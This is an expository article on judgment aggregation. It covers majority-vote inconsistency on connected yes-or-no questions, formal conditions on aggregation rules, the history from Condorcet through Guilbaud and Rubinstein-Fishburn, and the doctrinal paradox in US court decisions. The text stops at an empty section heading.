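# Judgment aggregation: how groups form consistent opinions on connected yes-or-no questions

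## How votes on connected yes-or-no questions can contradict each other

Judgment aggregation is the study of how a group can turn its members' yes-or-no judgments on logically connected questions into one set of group judgments. Courts, expert panels, cabinets and committees face this task whenever they must settle several questions and the answer to one bears on the answer to another. The subject belongs to social choice theory, the formal study of collective decisions, and economists, philosophers, political scientists, legal scholars and computer scientists all work on it. It grew out of a defect in majority voting, which can produce contradictory group judgments even when each member's own judgments are consistent.

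Votes on connected questions can contradict each other in a group of just three people. One of the settings in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief Merging and Judgment Aggregation* is a university hiring committee. The committee votes on p, "the candidate teaches well", on q, "the candidate does good research", and on "p and q", written p ∧ q.

| | p | q | p ∧ q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | accepts | accepts | accepts |
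| Member 2 | accepts | rejects | rejects |
| Member 3 | rejects | accepts | rejects |
| Majority | accepts | accepts | rejects |

The committee votes two to one that the candidate teaches well, two to one that the candidate does good research, and two to one that the candidate does not do both. These three conclusions contradict each other, and no member holds all of them.

The contradiction can arise because a different majority decides each vote. Members 1 and 2 accept p, members 1 and 3 accept q, and members 2 and 3 reject p ∧ q. Any two of these majorities share a member, but nobody belongs to all three, so nobody holds all three majority views. List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, the founding paper of the formal theory, explain that p and q each have a majority, but only a minority accepts both, here member 1 alone. The same result can occur in a larger group,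 such as 300 people in three blocs of 100, with each bloc voting like one member in the table. The best-known version of the example concerns a court that must decide whether a defendant broke a contract. List, Egré and Dietrich (2026), in *Supervaluationism about vagueness and indeterminacy*, use the same three rows to represent rival interpretations of vague or ambiguous language instead of people.

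### Agendas, judgment sets and aggregation rules

A proposition is a statement that each member accepts or rejects. The agenda is the set of propositions to be decided, each together with its negation. With ¬ for "not", the committee's agenda is

X = {p, ¬p, q, ¬q, p ∧ q, ¬(p ∧ q)}.

The agenda includes negations because List and Pettit count only assent as a judgment. A member who says no to q records this by accepting ¬q. Double negations cancel, and most authors keep tautologies and contradictions off the agenda.

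A judgment set, or opinion, consists of the agenda propositions that a person or group accepts. The members' judgment sets are

J₁ = {p, q, p ∧ q}, J₂ = {p, ¬q, ¬(p ∧ q)}, J₃ = {¬p, q, ¬(p ∧ q)}.

The list of all of them, (J₁, J₂, J₃), is a profile. An aggregation rule F is a function that assigns a collective judgment set F(J₁, …, Jₙ) to each admissible profile of n members. Majority voting on each proposition is the rule

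F(J₁, …, Jₙ) = {r ∈ X : more than n/2 of the members accept r},

and for the committee it yields {p, q, ¬(p ∧ q)}.

An aggregation rule is also called a "collective opinion function", a "judgment aggregation function" (List and Pettit) or a "collective judgment function" (Mongin 2018, *Judgment Aggregation*). The first term can mislead, because the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* uses it only for the probabilities that a group arrives at by pooling its members' probabilities, which are the output of a rule rather than the rule itself.

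Majority voting is one rule among many. List (2009), in *The theory of judgment aggregation*, gives a menu, and it is instructive to run some of it on the committee:

- A two-thirds rule, which accepts whatever at least two thirds of the members accept, returns the same contradiction as majority voting, since p, q and ¬(p ∧ q) each have exactly two thirds.
- A unanimity rule returns the empty set. The three members agree on nothing.
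- A dictatorship of member 1 returns J₁, whatever the others think.
- An inverse dictatorship returns the negation of everything that one fixed member accepts. With member 2 in that role the result is {¬p, q, p ∧ q}, also a contradiction.

### What makes a judgment set rational

Judgments are consistent if they can all be true together. A judgment set is complete if, for every proposition on the agenda, it contains that proposition or its negation. It is deductively closed if it contains every agenda proposition that follows from its members. J₁, J₂ and J₃ have all three properties. The majority's set {p, q, ¬(p ∧ q)} is complete but not consistent. It is also not deductively closed, because p and q together entail p ∧ q, which is missing.

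Any consistent and complete judgment set also satisfies closure. Suppose such a set entails some agenda proposition r but does not contain it. By completeness, it contains ¬r. It then both entails r and contains ¬r, which contradicts the assumption that it is consistent. Closure on its own is a much weaker requirement. Dietrich and List (2006), in *Judgment aggregation without full rationality*, point out that even an empty judgment set can satisfy it, and {p} does too, although it leaves q open.

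The word "consistent" can confuse readers of the older papers, because List and Pettit applied it to any judgment set that did not contain both a proposition and its negation. Endriss (2016), in *Judgment Aggregation*, calls this weaker property "complement-free". The majority's set has it, because its three conflicting propositions are inconsistent only when taken together, so in List and Pettit's terms the set fails only on closure. Under either definition, a fully rational group must meet the same requirements. List and colleagues note that a set is complete and consistent exactly when it is complete, complement-free and deductively closed. A closed, complement-free set must be consistent because an inconsistent set entails everything, so closure would put both p and ¬p into it.

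### The same problem in 0s and 1s

Binary voting strips away the logic. Each proposition and its negation become one issue, and an opinion becomes a string with a 1 for each proposition that the member accepts and a 0 for each one whose negation the member accepts. With the issues in the order p, q, p ∧ q, the committee members submit 111, 100 and 010. Three issues allow eight strings, but only four respect the meaning of "and":

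Z = {111, 100, 010, 000}.

The feasible strings are 111, 100, 010 and 000, which form the set Z. The other four are infeasible. *Aggregation of binary evaluations* (Dokow and Holzman, 2010) uses this Z as its first example. An aggregation rule is a function f: Zⁿ → Z, which takes n feasible strings to one feasible string. Taking the majority in each column of 111, 100 and 010 gives 110, which is not in Z.

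The two forms define an aggregator differently. In the logical form, majority voting is an aggregation rule that sometimes produces an irrational result. Dokow and Holzman do not count it as an aggregator over this Z, because they require an aggregator to accept every profile of feasible strings and return a feasible string. *The Common Structure of Paradoxes in Aggregation Theory* (2014) also uses binary voting, but it defines procedures on all possible profiles and treats the rationality of the output as a further property to investigate. The choice makes no substantive difference, but a theorem about "all aggregators" covers different rules in different papers. The plain binary form also cannot represent incomplete opinions. No string of 0s and 1s corresponds to the judgment set {p}, so Dokow and Holzman needed a separate paper for voters who abstain on some issues.

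Strings make it easy to see when two problems have the same structure. Suppose the committee's agenda is instead p, "if p then q" (written p → q) and q, in that order. List and Puppe (2007), in *Judgment aggregation*, give the feasible strings as {111, 100, 011, 010}. The committee's three strings are all feasible here too, but their majority, 110, is again infeasible. It means that the group accepts p, accepts that p implies q, and rejects q.

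Every agenda fixes one set of feasible strings, but the reverse does not hold. List and Puppe compare an agenda made up of p and "p or q" (written p ∨ q) with one made up of p ∧ q and p → q, each with the negations added. The possible cases are these:

| p | q | String for p, p ∨ q | String for p ∧ q, p → q |
|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | 11 | 11 |
| true | false | 11 | 00 |
| false | true | 01 | 01 |
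| false | false | 00 | 01 |

Both columns contain the strings 11, 01 and 00 but not 10, so the two agendas are the same problem in binary form. The strings don't show that one agenda contains the simple proposition p while the other contains only compound propositions. A group needs to know this if it wants to settle simple propositions first and work out the compound ones afterwards. The conditions that follow don't depend on this difference, because they refer only to who accepts what. Dokow and Holzman therefore regard the choice of logic as immaterial to their results, provided that there are finitely many propositions, each true or false, and a clear notion of consistency.

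### Conditions on an aggregation rule

Each of the committee's three members can submit any of the four feasible strings, so there are 4³ = 64 possible profiles. If a rule must assign one of the four feasible strings to each profile, there are 4⁶⁴, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸, possible rules. Social choice theorists narrow these down by stating conditions that a good rule should meet and then finding which rules meet them.

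The eight standard conditions below largely follow List and Puppe's statements of them. D is the set of all consistent and complete judgment sets on the agenda, r and s are any propositions on the agenda, and a prime (′) marks a second admissible profile.

| Condition | In words | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Universal domain | The rule accepts every profile of consistent and complete judgment sets. | The domain of F is Dⁿ. |
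| Collective rationality | The collective judgment set is always consistent and complete. | F(J₁, …, Jₙ) ∈ D for every admissible profile. |
| Unanimity | If all members submit the same judgment set, it becomes the group's. | F(J, …, J) = J. |
| Independence | The collective judgment on a proposition depends only on the members' judgments on that proposition. | If r ∈ Jᵢ ⇔ r ∈ Jᵢ′ for every i, then r ∈ F(J₁, …, Jₙ) ⇔ r ∈ F(J₁′, …, Jₙ′). |
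| Systematicity | Independence holds, and the same voting criterion applies to every proposition. | If r ∈ Jᵢ ⇔ s ∈ Jᵢ′ for every i, then r ∈ F(J₁, …, Jₙ) ⇔ s ∈ F(J₁′, …, Jₙ′). |
| Anonymity | Exchanging the members' judgment sets leaves the result unchanged. | F(J₁, …, Jₙ) = F(J₁′, …, Jₙ′) whenever one profile is a reordering of the other. |
| Monotonicity | Added support never turns an accepted proposition into a rejected one. | If the profiles differ only in member i, with r ∉ Jᵢ and r ∈ Jᵢ′, then r ∈ F(J₁, …, Jₙ) implies r ∈ F(J₁′, …, Jₙ′). |
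| Non-dictatorship | No single member's judgment set is always the group's. | There is no i such that F(J₁, …, Jₙ) = Jᵢ for every admissible profile. |

Some of these conditions imply others. Systematicity with r = s is independence. Anonymity excludes dictators in any group of two or more, because swapping a dictator's judgment set with another member's different one would change the result. The table's unanimity condition applies to whole judgment sets. Endriss uses a stronger version, which requires the group to accept any single proposition that every member accepts, even if the members disagree about the rest. Given universal domain and independence, the whole-set version implies Endriss's. If everyone accepts r in one profile, universal domain allows a second profile in which all members submit the same judgment set containing r. The group accepts r in the second profile by unanimity,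 so by independence it also accepts r in the first.

Some of the conditions are easier to defend than others. List and Pettit call universal domain "scarcely contestable", because the success of a satisfactory procedure should not depend on which opinions people happen to hold. Independence is more open to dispute, because it bars the committee from working out its view on p ∧ q from its votes on p and q, which many people would think the obvious thing to do. Mongin credits Dietrich with an argument for independence, which is that it prevents whoever draws up the agenda from overturning the group's judgment on one proposition by adding or removing others. Mongin also notes that this protection is only partial, since a suitable choice of the language in which the group frames its questions can still sway the outcome. He sees little to recommend the extra demand in systematicity beyond the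 fact that many voting rules satisfy it. A committee might reasonably want to require a bare majority for "teaches well" and a unanimous vote for "does both", and systematicity rules that out.

Majority voting in the committee meets seven of the eight conditions:

- It gives a result for each of the 64 profiles, so universal domain holds.
- If all three members submit the same judgment set, every proposition in it has three votes and every other proposition has none. That is unanimity.
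- The test for each of the six agenda propositions is whether it has at least two votes. Votes on other propositions play no part, and the threshold never varies, so both independence and systematicity hold.
- Reordering the rows of the table changes no column total, which gives anonymity.
- An extra vote cannot push a total below two, so the rule is monotonic.
- The majority's string, 110, belongs to no member, and this one profile is enough to show that nobody is a dictator.

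The remaining condition, collective rationality, requires completeness and consistency. Majority voting satisfies completeness here because each member accepts exactly one of r and ¬r, and three votes cannot tie. An even number of votes can tie. For example, if two members submit 100 and 010, they agree on ¬(p ∧ q) but tie on p and q. Majority voting fails consistency on this agenda when one of the three members submits 111, another 100 and another 010. This happens in only six of the 64 profiles, which are the six orderings of the opening table, but the condition requires consistency in every profile, so a single failure violates it. List and Pettit proved that on this agenda no aggregation rule satisfies universal domain, collective rationality, systematicity and anonymity together.

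## From Condorcet to general theories of binary voting, 1785 to 1986

List and Pettit published their theorem in 2002, but the contradiction behind it had been in print since 1785. The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician and philosopher, found it while studying elections and juries. In his 1785 *Essai* on majority decisions, he advised groups to break a complicated question into simple propositions and to take each voter's view on every proposition, not just on the final result. The French mathematician Georges-Théodule Guilbaud explains in *Theories of the General Interest, and the Logical Problem of Aggregation* (1952) that, under this method, a ranking of candidates is also a set of propositions. A voter who ranks x first, y second and z third accepts "x is better than y", "y is better than z" and "x is better than z".

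### Condorcet's cycle as yes-or-no votes

Suppose three voters rank the candidates in the orders xyz, yzx and zxy. Their ballots contain these answers:

| | x over y | y over z | x over z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voter 1 (xyz) | yes | yes | yes |
| Voter 2 (yzx) | no | yes | no |
| Voter 3 (zxy) | yes | no | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

The majority prefers x to y, y to z, and z to x, so its preferences form a cycle. In 0s and 1s, the voters submit 111, 010 and 100, and the majority string is 110. The hiring committee had the same strings, but only four strings were feasible in that problem. Here six are feasible, one for each possible ranking. The two infeasible strings, 110 and 001, represent the two possible cycles.

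Condorcet called the majority's propositions an "inconsistent system", as Mongin reports in *The doctrinal paradox, the discursive dilemma, and logical aggregation theory* (2012). Mongin takes the phrase as a sign that Condorcet saw a failure of logic here, not something peculiar to preferences. One of Condorcet's jury examples, retold in *Guilbaud's Theorem* (Eckert and Monjardet, 2009), supports that reading because it involves no ranking. A jury votes on "it is proven that the accused is guilty" and "it is proven that the accused is innocent". Eleven jurors accept only the statement about guilt, seven accept only the one about innocence, and six accept neither. The largest bloc thinks guilt is proven, but 13 of the 24 jurors reject that statement and 17 reject the other. Voting on each proposition therefore yields "neither is proven", which is consistent but is the opinion of the smallest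 bloc.

The circle can also arise when voters are split unevenly among the rankings. Guilbaud gives a version of Condorcet's example with 60 voters, of whom 23 rank the candidates xyz, 17 yzx, 10 zxy, 8 zyx and 2 yxz. Here x beats y by 33 to 27, y beats z by 42 to 18, and z beats x by 35 to 25. He also worked out how often this happens if all six rankings are equally likely for every voter. With three voters it happens in 12 of the 216 profiles, or 5.6%. The figure rises to 8.4% with 25 voters and approaches 8.8% as the number of voters grows, according to Monjardet (2005), in *Social choice theory and the "Centre de Mathématique Sociale"*.

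### May's theorem on a single question

Majority voting has no such trouble with a single question, and there is a strong argument for using it there. Kenneth May, an American mathematician, proved in 1952 that it is the only rule that meets three conditions. Grandi (2014), in *Logical Frameworks for Multiagent Aggregation*, presents the theorem with votes of 1 for yes, −1 for no and 0 for indifference. The group's result is also 1, −1 or 0, where 0 is a tie. One of the conditions is anonymity, and the other two are these:

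- Neutrality: if every voter switches sides, so does the result.
- Positive responsiveness: if the result is yes or a tie, and one voter then moves towards yes, the result is yes.

The proof starts from anonymity, which implies that only the numbers of yes and no votes matter. Suppose the two numbers are equal. If all voters switch sides, the numbers stay equal, so the result must stay the same. But neutrality requires the result to reverse, so it must be a tie. Now suppose there are more yes votes than no votes. If the surplus yes voters were indifferent instead, the result would be a tie. By positive responsiveness, the result becomes yes when the first of them returns to yes, and it stays yes as the others follow. By neutrality, no wins whenever there are more no votes. Majority voting itself meets all three conditions, so it is the only rule that does.

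May's argument covers a choice between two options, where no circle can arise, as Mongin notes in *Une source méconnue de la théorie de l'agrégation des jugements* (2012). It does not carry over to connected questions. Suppose a group wants to settle "x over y", "y over z" and "x over z" separately, and wants May's three conditions to hold for each. By his theorem, the group must then use a majority vote on each question, and the three voters in the table above end up with a circle. A group that insists on a consistent ranking has to give up one of May's conditions or stop settling the questions separately.

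### Guilbaud's theorem

Guilbaud asked which rules would always avoid the contradiction. He then worked at an economics institute in Paris, where the American economist Kenneth Arrow lectured in June 1952. Arrow had recently proved that, under a few mild conditions, only a dictatorship can turn every combination of individual rankings of three or more options into a group ranking. Guilbaud's paper appeared in the same journal issue as the lecture and had a wider scope.

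Guilbaud wrote of "opinions" in general, arguing that whatever members express in a vote can be written as yes-or-no answers to a series of questions. A logical relation between questions is then a list of forbidden combinations of answers, the infeasible strings of binary voting. He coined the term "Condorcet effect" for the case in which every member gives a permitted combination but the group's answers form a forbidden one. Majority voting by an odd number of members cannot produce this effect with two questions, because the two majorities always share a member, whose answers match the group's and are therefore permitted. It can produce the effect with three questions, as Condorcet's cycle shows.

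There are too many possible rules to check one by one. Even if the group must apply the same rule to every question, there are 16 rules for two members, 256 for three, 65,536 for four and more than four billion for five. Guilbaud instead studied which coalitions are winning under a given rule. A coalition is any set of members, and it is winning if the group adopts its answer whenever its members agree and everyone else gives the opposite answer.

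Suppose the group applies the same rule to each question separately and wants the resulting answers to be consistent however the questions are logically related. The following proof, slightly shortened from Eckert and Monjardet's reconstruction, shows that the group must then always adopt the answers of one particular member.

1. Of any coalition C and its complement (everybody else), exactly one wins. Let C accept q and let the complement reject it. The group must side with one of them. If it sides with C by accepting q, it has to reject ¬q, which C also rejects. So C prevails whether its members vote yes or no. If the group sides with the complement, the same reasoning makes the complement the winner.
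2. A winning coalition still wins when new members join. Suppose C wins and D contains C. Let q imply r, and let exactly C accept q and exactly D accept r. Nobody accepts q and rejects r, so all members are consistent. The group accepts q and must therefore accept r, which means that D wins.
3. Any three winning coalitions have a member in common. Suppose U, V and W have none. Take three propositions that cannot all be true but have no other connection, and let exactly U accept the first, V the second and W the third. No member accepts all three, so all members are consistent, but the group accepts all three and contradicts itself.
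4. The overlap of two winning coalitions U and V wins too. Otherwise its complement would win, by step 1. But nobody belongs to U, to V and to the complement of their overlap, so this would violate step 3.
5. One member decides everything. There are finitely many winning coalitions, so we can take the overlap of two of them, then the overlap of that with a third, and so on through the list. By step 4 the coalition M that remains at the end is itself winning, and it lies inside every other winning coalition. M cannot be empty, since step 2 would then make every coalition winning, against step 1. Suppose M had two or more members, and let i be one of them. Then i alone does not win, because a winning coalition has to contain all of M. By step 1, everybody except i wins. But that coalition does not contain all of M either. So M consists of one person, and by step 2 every coalition that includes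 this person wins.

Many rules pass steps 1 and 2. Guilbaud called them majorities "in the broad sense", and proved that they are the rules that never produce a contradiction between two questions. They include ordinary majority voting in a group of odd size, some systems of weighted votes, and majority voting in which one member breaks ties. One of his examples is a committee of seven, A to G, in which the trios ABC, ADE, AFG, BDF, BEG, CDG and CEF each outvote the other four members. All seven members have equal standing, and no set of numerical weights reproduces the rule. The rule fails at step 3 because ABC, ADE and BDF have no member in common.

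Mathematicians call a collection of coalitions with these properties an ultrafilter. It sorts all coalitions into "large" and "small" under four rules. The whole group is large and the empty coalition is small, any coalition that contains a large one is large, the overlap of two large coalitions is large, and exactly one of any coalition and its complement is large. In a finite group, an ultrafilter singles out one person because the overlapping in step 5 comes to an end. In an infinite group, the overlapping need not end, so there may be no such person. For example, one can count a coalition as large if it leaves out only finitely many people, and use the axiom of choice to sort the remaining coalitions. Then no person belongs to every large coalition, because the coalition of everyone else is also large. Peter Fishburn, an American decision theorist, pointed out in 1970 that Arrow's dictatorship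 result fails for infinite populations, and the ultrafilter proofs that followed show why.

The theorem is less damaging than it may look, because Guilbaud required a rule that gives consistent results under every possible logical relation. Eckert and Monjardet compare it with List and Pettit's result. Guilbaud excluded every rule except dictatorship, while List and Pettit excluded only the anonymous rules. However, List and Pettit needed just one small agenda. A committee with a fixed agenda cannot conclude from Guilbaud's theorem that its own votes will clash, and Guilbaud knew this. For example, majority voting produces no cycle if an assembly is choosing between a low, a medium and a high budget and nobody ranks the medium one last.

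He also considered letting the rule vary from question to question, as when a club requires a larger majority to amend its statutes than to settle routine business. This does not help if the rule must respect every logical relation. When two questions are equivalent, each member gives both the same answer, so the group must too, and it is guaranteed to do so only if it applies the same rule to both.

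### How much Guilbaud proved

Historians of the subject disagree about how much of this Guilbaud established in 1952. Monjardet credits him with a proof of the general result. Eckert and Monjardet, more cautiously, call his proof "intuitive", a word from one of his footnotes, and say that he used ultrafilters only implicitly. Mongin leaves open whether Guilbaud's skilful but very informal steps amount to a proof or only prepare one. He adds that the ultrafilter argument is not there as such, because Guilbaud stopped reasoning about winning coalitions when he turned from two questions to three.

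That last point is hard to reconcile with the text. In the passage on three questions, Guilbaud argues that the common part of two majorities must itself be a majority, then splits a majority of three into smaller parts to show that one of its members must be a majority alone. These are essentially steps 4 and 5. But he works with sample coalitions such as ABC, ends by saying that one can repeat the reasoning, and never defines an agenda or a set of permitted opinions. (The footnote about intuitive reasoning concerns his argument for two questions.) He evidently recognised the structure, because in handwritten notes that Eckert and Monjardet quote, he explained that he could have mentioned filters, which the French mathematician Henri Cartan had introduced in 1937, but found the allusion pompous and thought that filters belonged to the study of the infinite. It seems that Guilbaud had the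 idea of the proof and his readers supplied the precise general statement.

### The Ostrogorski paradox

Party elections can produce the same kind of contradiction. The political scientists Douglas Rae and Hans Daudt described it in 1976 and named it after Moisei Ostrogorski, an early critic of political parties. Five voters choose between parties R and L, which take opposite positions on three issues. Each voter supports the party they agree with on most issues.

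| | Issue 1 | Issue 2 | Issue 3 | Party vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voter 1 | R | R | L | R |
| Voter 2 | R | L | R | R |
| Voter 3 | L | R | R | R |
| Voter 4 | L | L | L | L |
| Voter 5 | L | L | L | L |
| Majority | L | L | L | R |

R wins the election by 3 to 2, although L's position has a majority of 3 to 2 on every issue. The party vote does not record how far each voter agrees with each party. R's three supporters each agree with L on one issue, and L's two supporters agree with L on all three, so L's positions fill nine of the fifteen entries in the issue columns.

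This is a Condorcet effect with four questions. Each voter's answers form a string of four digits, with 1 for R and 0 for L, and the fourth digit is the party vote. A string is feasible if its fourth digit matches the majority of its first three. The voters submit the feasible strings 1101, 1011, 0111, 0000 and 0000, but the majority string is 0001, which is infeasible because its first three digits are all 0 and its fourth is 1.

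The link between issues and party is an assumption about how people vote, though, not a logical necessity. Voter 1 might care more about issue 3 than about the other two together and vote for L, in which case L would win the election as well.

### Wilson, Rubinstein and Fishburn

Rankings, verdicts and party votes can all be described as answers to yes-or-no questions, with some combinations of answers forbidden. In *On the theory of aggregation* (1975), the American economist Robert Wilson asked whether procedures for combining things other than preferences face restrictions like Arrow's. Grandi credits him with introducing binary aggregation, which is binary voting with any set X of feasible strings. X can come from logic, from the definition of a ranking or from anywhere else. Researchers can also study one X at a time, whereas Guilbaud had looked for a single rule that would work for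 every X.

Rubinstein and Fishburn (1986), in *Algebraic aggregation theory*, extended this to answers other than yes and no. In their framework, an opinion is a list of m elements of a field (a number system with addition, subtraction, multiplication and division). They studied rules that satisfy independence and the stronger, entry-by-entry version of unanimity.

Suppose m is at least three and X consists of all lists (x₁, …, xₘ) that satisfy one linear equation, b₁x₁ + … + bₘxₘ = b, where b₁, …, bₘ are all nonzero. Rubinstein and Fishburn proved that every rule of this kind is then additive. If the entries are real numbers and the rule is also continuous or monotone, the group's list is a weighted sum of the members' lists, with weights that add up to 1.

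With real numbers, then, members can share influence. Suppose three advisers divide a budget of 100 between three departments as (50, 30, 20), (20, 50, 30) and (20, 10, 70). The average is (30, 30, 40), which also adds up to 100. The median in each position, the closest thing to a majority vote, gives (20, 30, 30), which adds up to only 80. Averages work here because the constraint is linear. They fail for right-angled triangles, where the constraint is not linear, an example Guilbaud took from the economist Antoine Augustin Cournot. Triangles with sides 3, 4, 5 and 5, 12, 13 are both right-angled, but their average, 4, 8, 9, is not.

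Yes-or-no answers also form a field if 1 + 1 = 0. Take the agenda p, q and "exactly one of p and q". Its feasible strings, 000, 011, 101 and 110, are the solutions of x₁ + x₂ + x₃ = 0. For three members, the theorem allows only the three dictatorships and the rule that accepts a proposition when an odd number of members accept it. If the members submit 110, 101 and 011, the odd-number rule returns 000, which is feasible, while majority voting returns 111, which is not. No real committee would want the odd-number rule, since a second supporter turns an accepted proposition into a rejected one. But the rule shows that a group can settle connected questions separately and consistently without a dictator.

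Another of their theorems shows that if the field is finite and X is not a linear subspace or a shifted copy of one, every weighted-sum rule that meets the two conditions is a dictatorship. The hiring committee's set {111, 100, 010, 000} is one such X. A subspace of strings of 0s and 1s, or a shifted copy of one, must contain the sum of any three of its strings, but 111 + 100 + 010 = 001, which is infeasible. The theorem does not apply to majority voting, which is not a weighted sum in this arithmetic.

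### Why later authors started again

The researchers who founded judgment aggregation around 2002 made little use of this work. According to Mongin, List and Pettit did not know of Guilbaud's paper. This is partly because Guilbaud published in French, but an abridged English translation in 1966 also attracted hardly any attention. Mongin partly blames Guilbaud himself, who disliked the axiomatic method and kept returning from judgments in general to preferences. Even Arrow, who in 1963 praised the paper as a "remarkable exposition" and discussed its result for two questions, passed over the dictatorship theorem. Isaac Todhunter, the main nineteenth-century historian of probability, had dismissed Condorcet's work on systems of propositions as "of too little value to detain us any longer".

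None of this explains the neglect of Wilson or of Rubinstein and Fishburn, who wrote in English and in the style of modern economics. Their work was probably neglected because the new research grew out of law and philosophy. According to Mongin, the philosopher Philip Pettit took the problem from two American legal theorists, Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager, who had been studying how courts with several judges reach a verdict.

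## Courts that vote on the issues or on the outcome, from 1986

Legal theories of judging used to describe a single judge working alone, although appeal courts nearly always sit in panels. In *Unpacking the Court*, Kornhauser and Sager (1986) asked what changes when several judges have to produce one decision. They distinguished "preference aggregation", as when three children choose between a film and miniature golf, from "judgment aggregation", as when three racecourse stewards rule on whether one jockey improperly cut off another. None of the children's preferences can be wrong, but if the stewards disagree, at least one of them is mistaken. Kornhauser and Sager treated the work of courts as judgment aggregation.

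### A valid contract and a breach

Their best-known example is an invented lawsuit, simpler than real contract law. A plaintiff claims damages for breach of contract. The defendant has to pay if, and only if, there was a valid contract and the defendant breached it. Three judges agree on this rule but not on how it applies:

| | Valid contract? | Breach? | Damages? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | yes | no | no |
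| Judge B | no | yes | no |
| Judge C | yes | yes | yes |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Under case-by-case voting, also called outcome voting, each judge reaches a verdict alone and the court counts the verdicts. The defendant wins two to one. Under issue-by-issue voting, the court takes a majority vote on each issue and then applies the law to the results. It finds that the contract was valid and the defendant breached it, so the defendant has to pay.

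The doctrinal paradox occurs when these two methods give different results. "Doctrine" here means the law that determines which issues a case raises and what verdict follows from the answers. Either method gives the court a consistent position, which is one reason Mongin distinguishes the paradox from the contradiction that arises when a group accepts every majority result at once.

Nash, in *A context-sensitive voting protocol paradigm for multimember courts* (2003), quotes Kornhauser and Sager's conditions for the paradox in a simple dispute, where the plaintiff has to win every issue. Most of the judges must decide at least one issue against the plaintiff, but no majority may do so on the same issue. With three judges and two issues, this requires the pattern in the table, in which one judge sides with the plaintiff on both issues and each of the others sides with the defendant on a different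 one. If there are three issues and each judge decides a different one for the defendant, all three would rule for the defendant, even though the plaintiff wins every issue by two to one.

### Who described the paradox first

Writers on judgment aggregation usually trace the doctrinal paradox to the 1986 article, but Mongin objects that it isn't there. He finds it first in a 1992 paper by Kornhauser alone, and says it became central only when Kornhauser and Sager illustrated it with the contract case in *The One and the Many* (1993).

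The 1986 article does not support his claim. Near the end, Kornhauser and Sager describe an appeal against a criminal conviction. The defendant argues that the police coerced a confession and that the jury was improperly selected, and either fault would be enough to overturn the conviction. One judge accepts only the argument about the confession, another accepts only the one about the jury, and the third accepts neither. Two of the three would therefore overturn the conviction, but each argument fails by two to one. Kornhauser and Sager call the result of voting issue by issue "paradoxical", and give a reason for and against both this method and voting on the outcome.

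This case has the same structure as the contract case. The conviction stands only if the confession was admissible and the jury was properly chosen, just as damages are due only if there was a contract and a breach. Mongin is right about the rest, because the 1986 article contains neither the name "doctrinal paradox" nor a general definition nor the contract example. It seems fair to credit the discovery to Kornhauser and Sager in 1986 and the definition to Kornhauser in 1992. Kornhauser and Sager evidently agree, since their list of earlier work on the paradox in *The Many as One* (2004) begins with the 1986 article.

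### Clashes in real courts

Two other American scholars, David Post and Steven Salop, wrote about the problem in 1992 and called it the Tidewater Paradox, after a Supreme Court case from the 1940s. Cohen's *The Precedent-Based Voting Paradox* (2010) analyses several later examples, including Eastern Enterprises v. Apfel (1998). In that case, a company that had left the coal business in 1965 challenged a 1992 Act of Congress that made it fund lifetime health benefits for some of its former miners. It argued that the Act took its property in breach of the Constitution's Takings Clause, and was so arbitrary that it also breached the Due Process Clause. Either breach would make the Act unconstitutional.

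| Justices | Breach of the Takings Clause? | Breach of the Due Process Clause? | Unconstitutional? |
|---|---|---|---|
| O'Connor and three others | yes | no | yes |
| Kennedy | no | yes | yes |
| Breyer and three others | no | no | no |
| Majority | no (5–4) | no (8–1) | yes (5–4) |

The Court followed the votes on the outcome. The company won, although a majority had rejected each of its arguments.

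A federal appeals court did the opposite in Hanover 3201 Realty v. Village Supermarkets (2015), which Post discusses in *Wild voting paradox case in the 3rd Circuit* on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy. Hanover had agreed to have a supermarket built on its land for the Wegmans chain. It sued the owner of a local rival store under antitrust law, claiming that the rival had filed baseless objections to its building permits to keep Wegmans out. The suit could continue only if Hanover had standing, meaning the right to bring this claim, and the rival lacked the immunity that US law gives to people who petition the government.

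| Judge | Does Hanover have standing? | Is the rival immune? | Should the suit continue, in this judge's own view? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fuentes | yes | no | yes |
| Ambro | no | no | no |
| Greenberg | yes | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | no | no |

Judge Ambro would have ended the suit if he had been deciding alone. But he had lost the vote on standing, and he thought he should accept his colleagues' view and go on to immunity. He agreed with Judge Fuentes on immunity, so he voted to let the suit continue, and it did. Judge Greenberg dissented.

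The paradox can also occur in a case that seems to raise a single issue. In Hein v. Freedom from Religion Foundation (2007), the Supreme Court had to decide whether taxpayers could sue over executive branch spending that they said unconstitutionally supported religion. The parties disagreed about whether a 1968 precedent, Flast v. Cohen, gave taxpayers that right. Two justices raised the further question of whether to overrule the precedent.

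| Justices | Keep the precedent? | Does it cover this case? | Can the taxpayers sue? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alito, Roberts, Kennedy | yes | no | no |
| Scalia, Thomas | no | yes | no |
| Souter, Stevens, Ginsburg, Breyer | yes | yes | yes |
| Majority | yes (7–2) | yes (6–3) | no (5–4) |

The Court again followed the outcome votes, and the taxpayers lost. Scalia and Thomas thought the precedent plainly covered the case, so they might have sided with the four dissenters if they had felt bound by it. Cohen's practical lesson for lawyers is that asking the Court to overrule a precedent can win a case even if only one justice agrees.

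### How often it happens

Nobody has established how common these clashes are. Post guesses in The Volokh Conspiracy that they "must happen a lot", while most of the scholars Cohen cites consider them rare. Cohen compares two lists of clashes in US Supreme Court history. Michael Meyerson's has 14 cases, and John Rogers's, which runs to 1990, has 14 and possibly 16. Merging them and adding cases from the legal scholar Maxwell Stearns's work gives up to 20. Cohen then adds 11 cases of the Hein type, nine of them about the Constitution. He says earlier writers had overlooked some of these and misclassified others, so the two groups may overlap.

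These are collections of cases that scholars happened to notice. Estimating how often the two methods clash would require a defined sample of decisions, with every judge's view on every issue, and judges who vote on the outcome often don't give their views on every issue. In Eastern Enterprises, O'Connor wrote that her opinion "need not address" the due process claim. Cohen counts her group as rejecting the claim because her remarks about it were so dismissive, and the paradox in that case depends on this reading. *The Doctrinal Paradox & International Law* (Chilton and Tingley 2012) compiles data on international courts' voting procedures and rates of dissent. But a dissent rate is a poor substitute for a count of clashes, because judges can disagree in many ways and both methods will still give the same result.

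### Voting on the outcome

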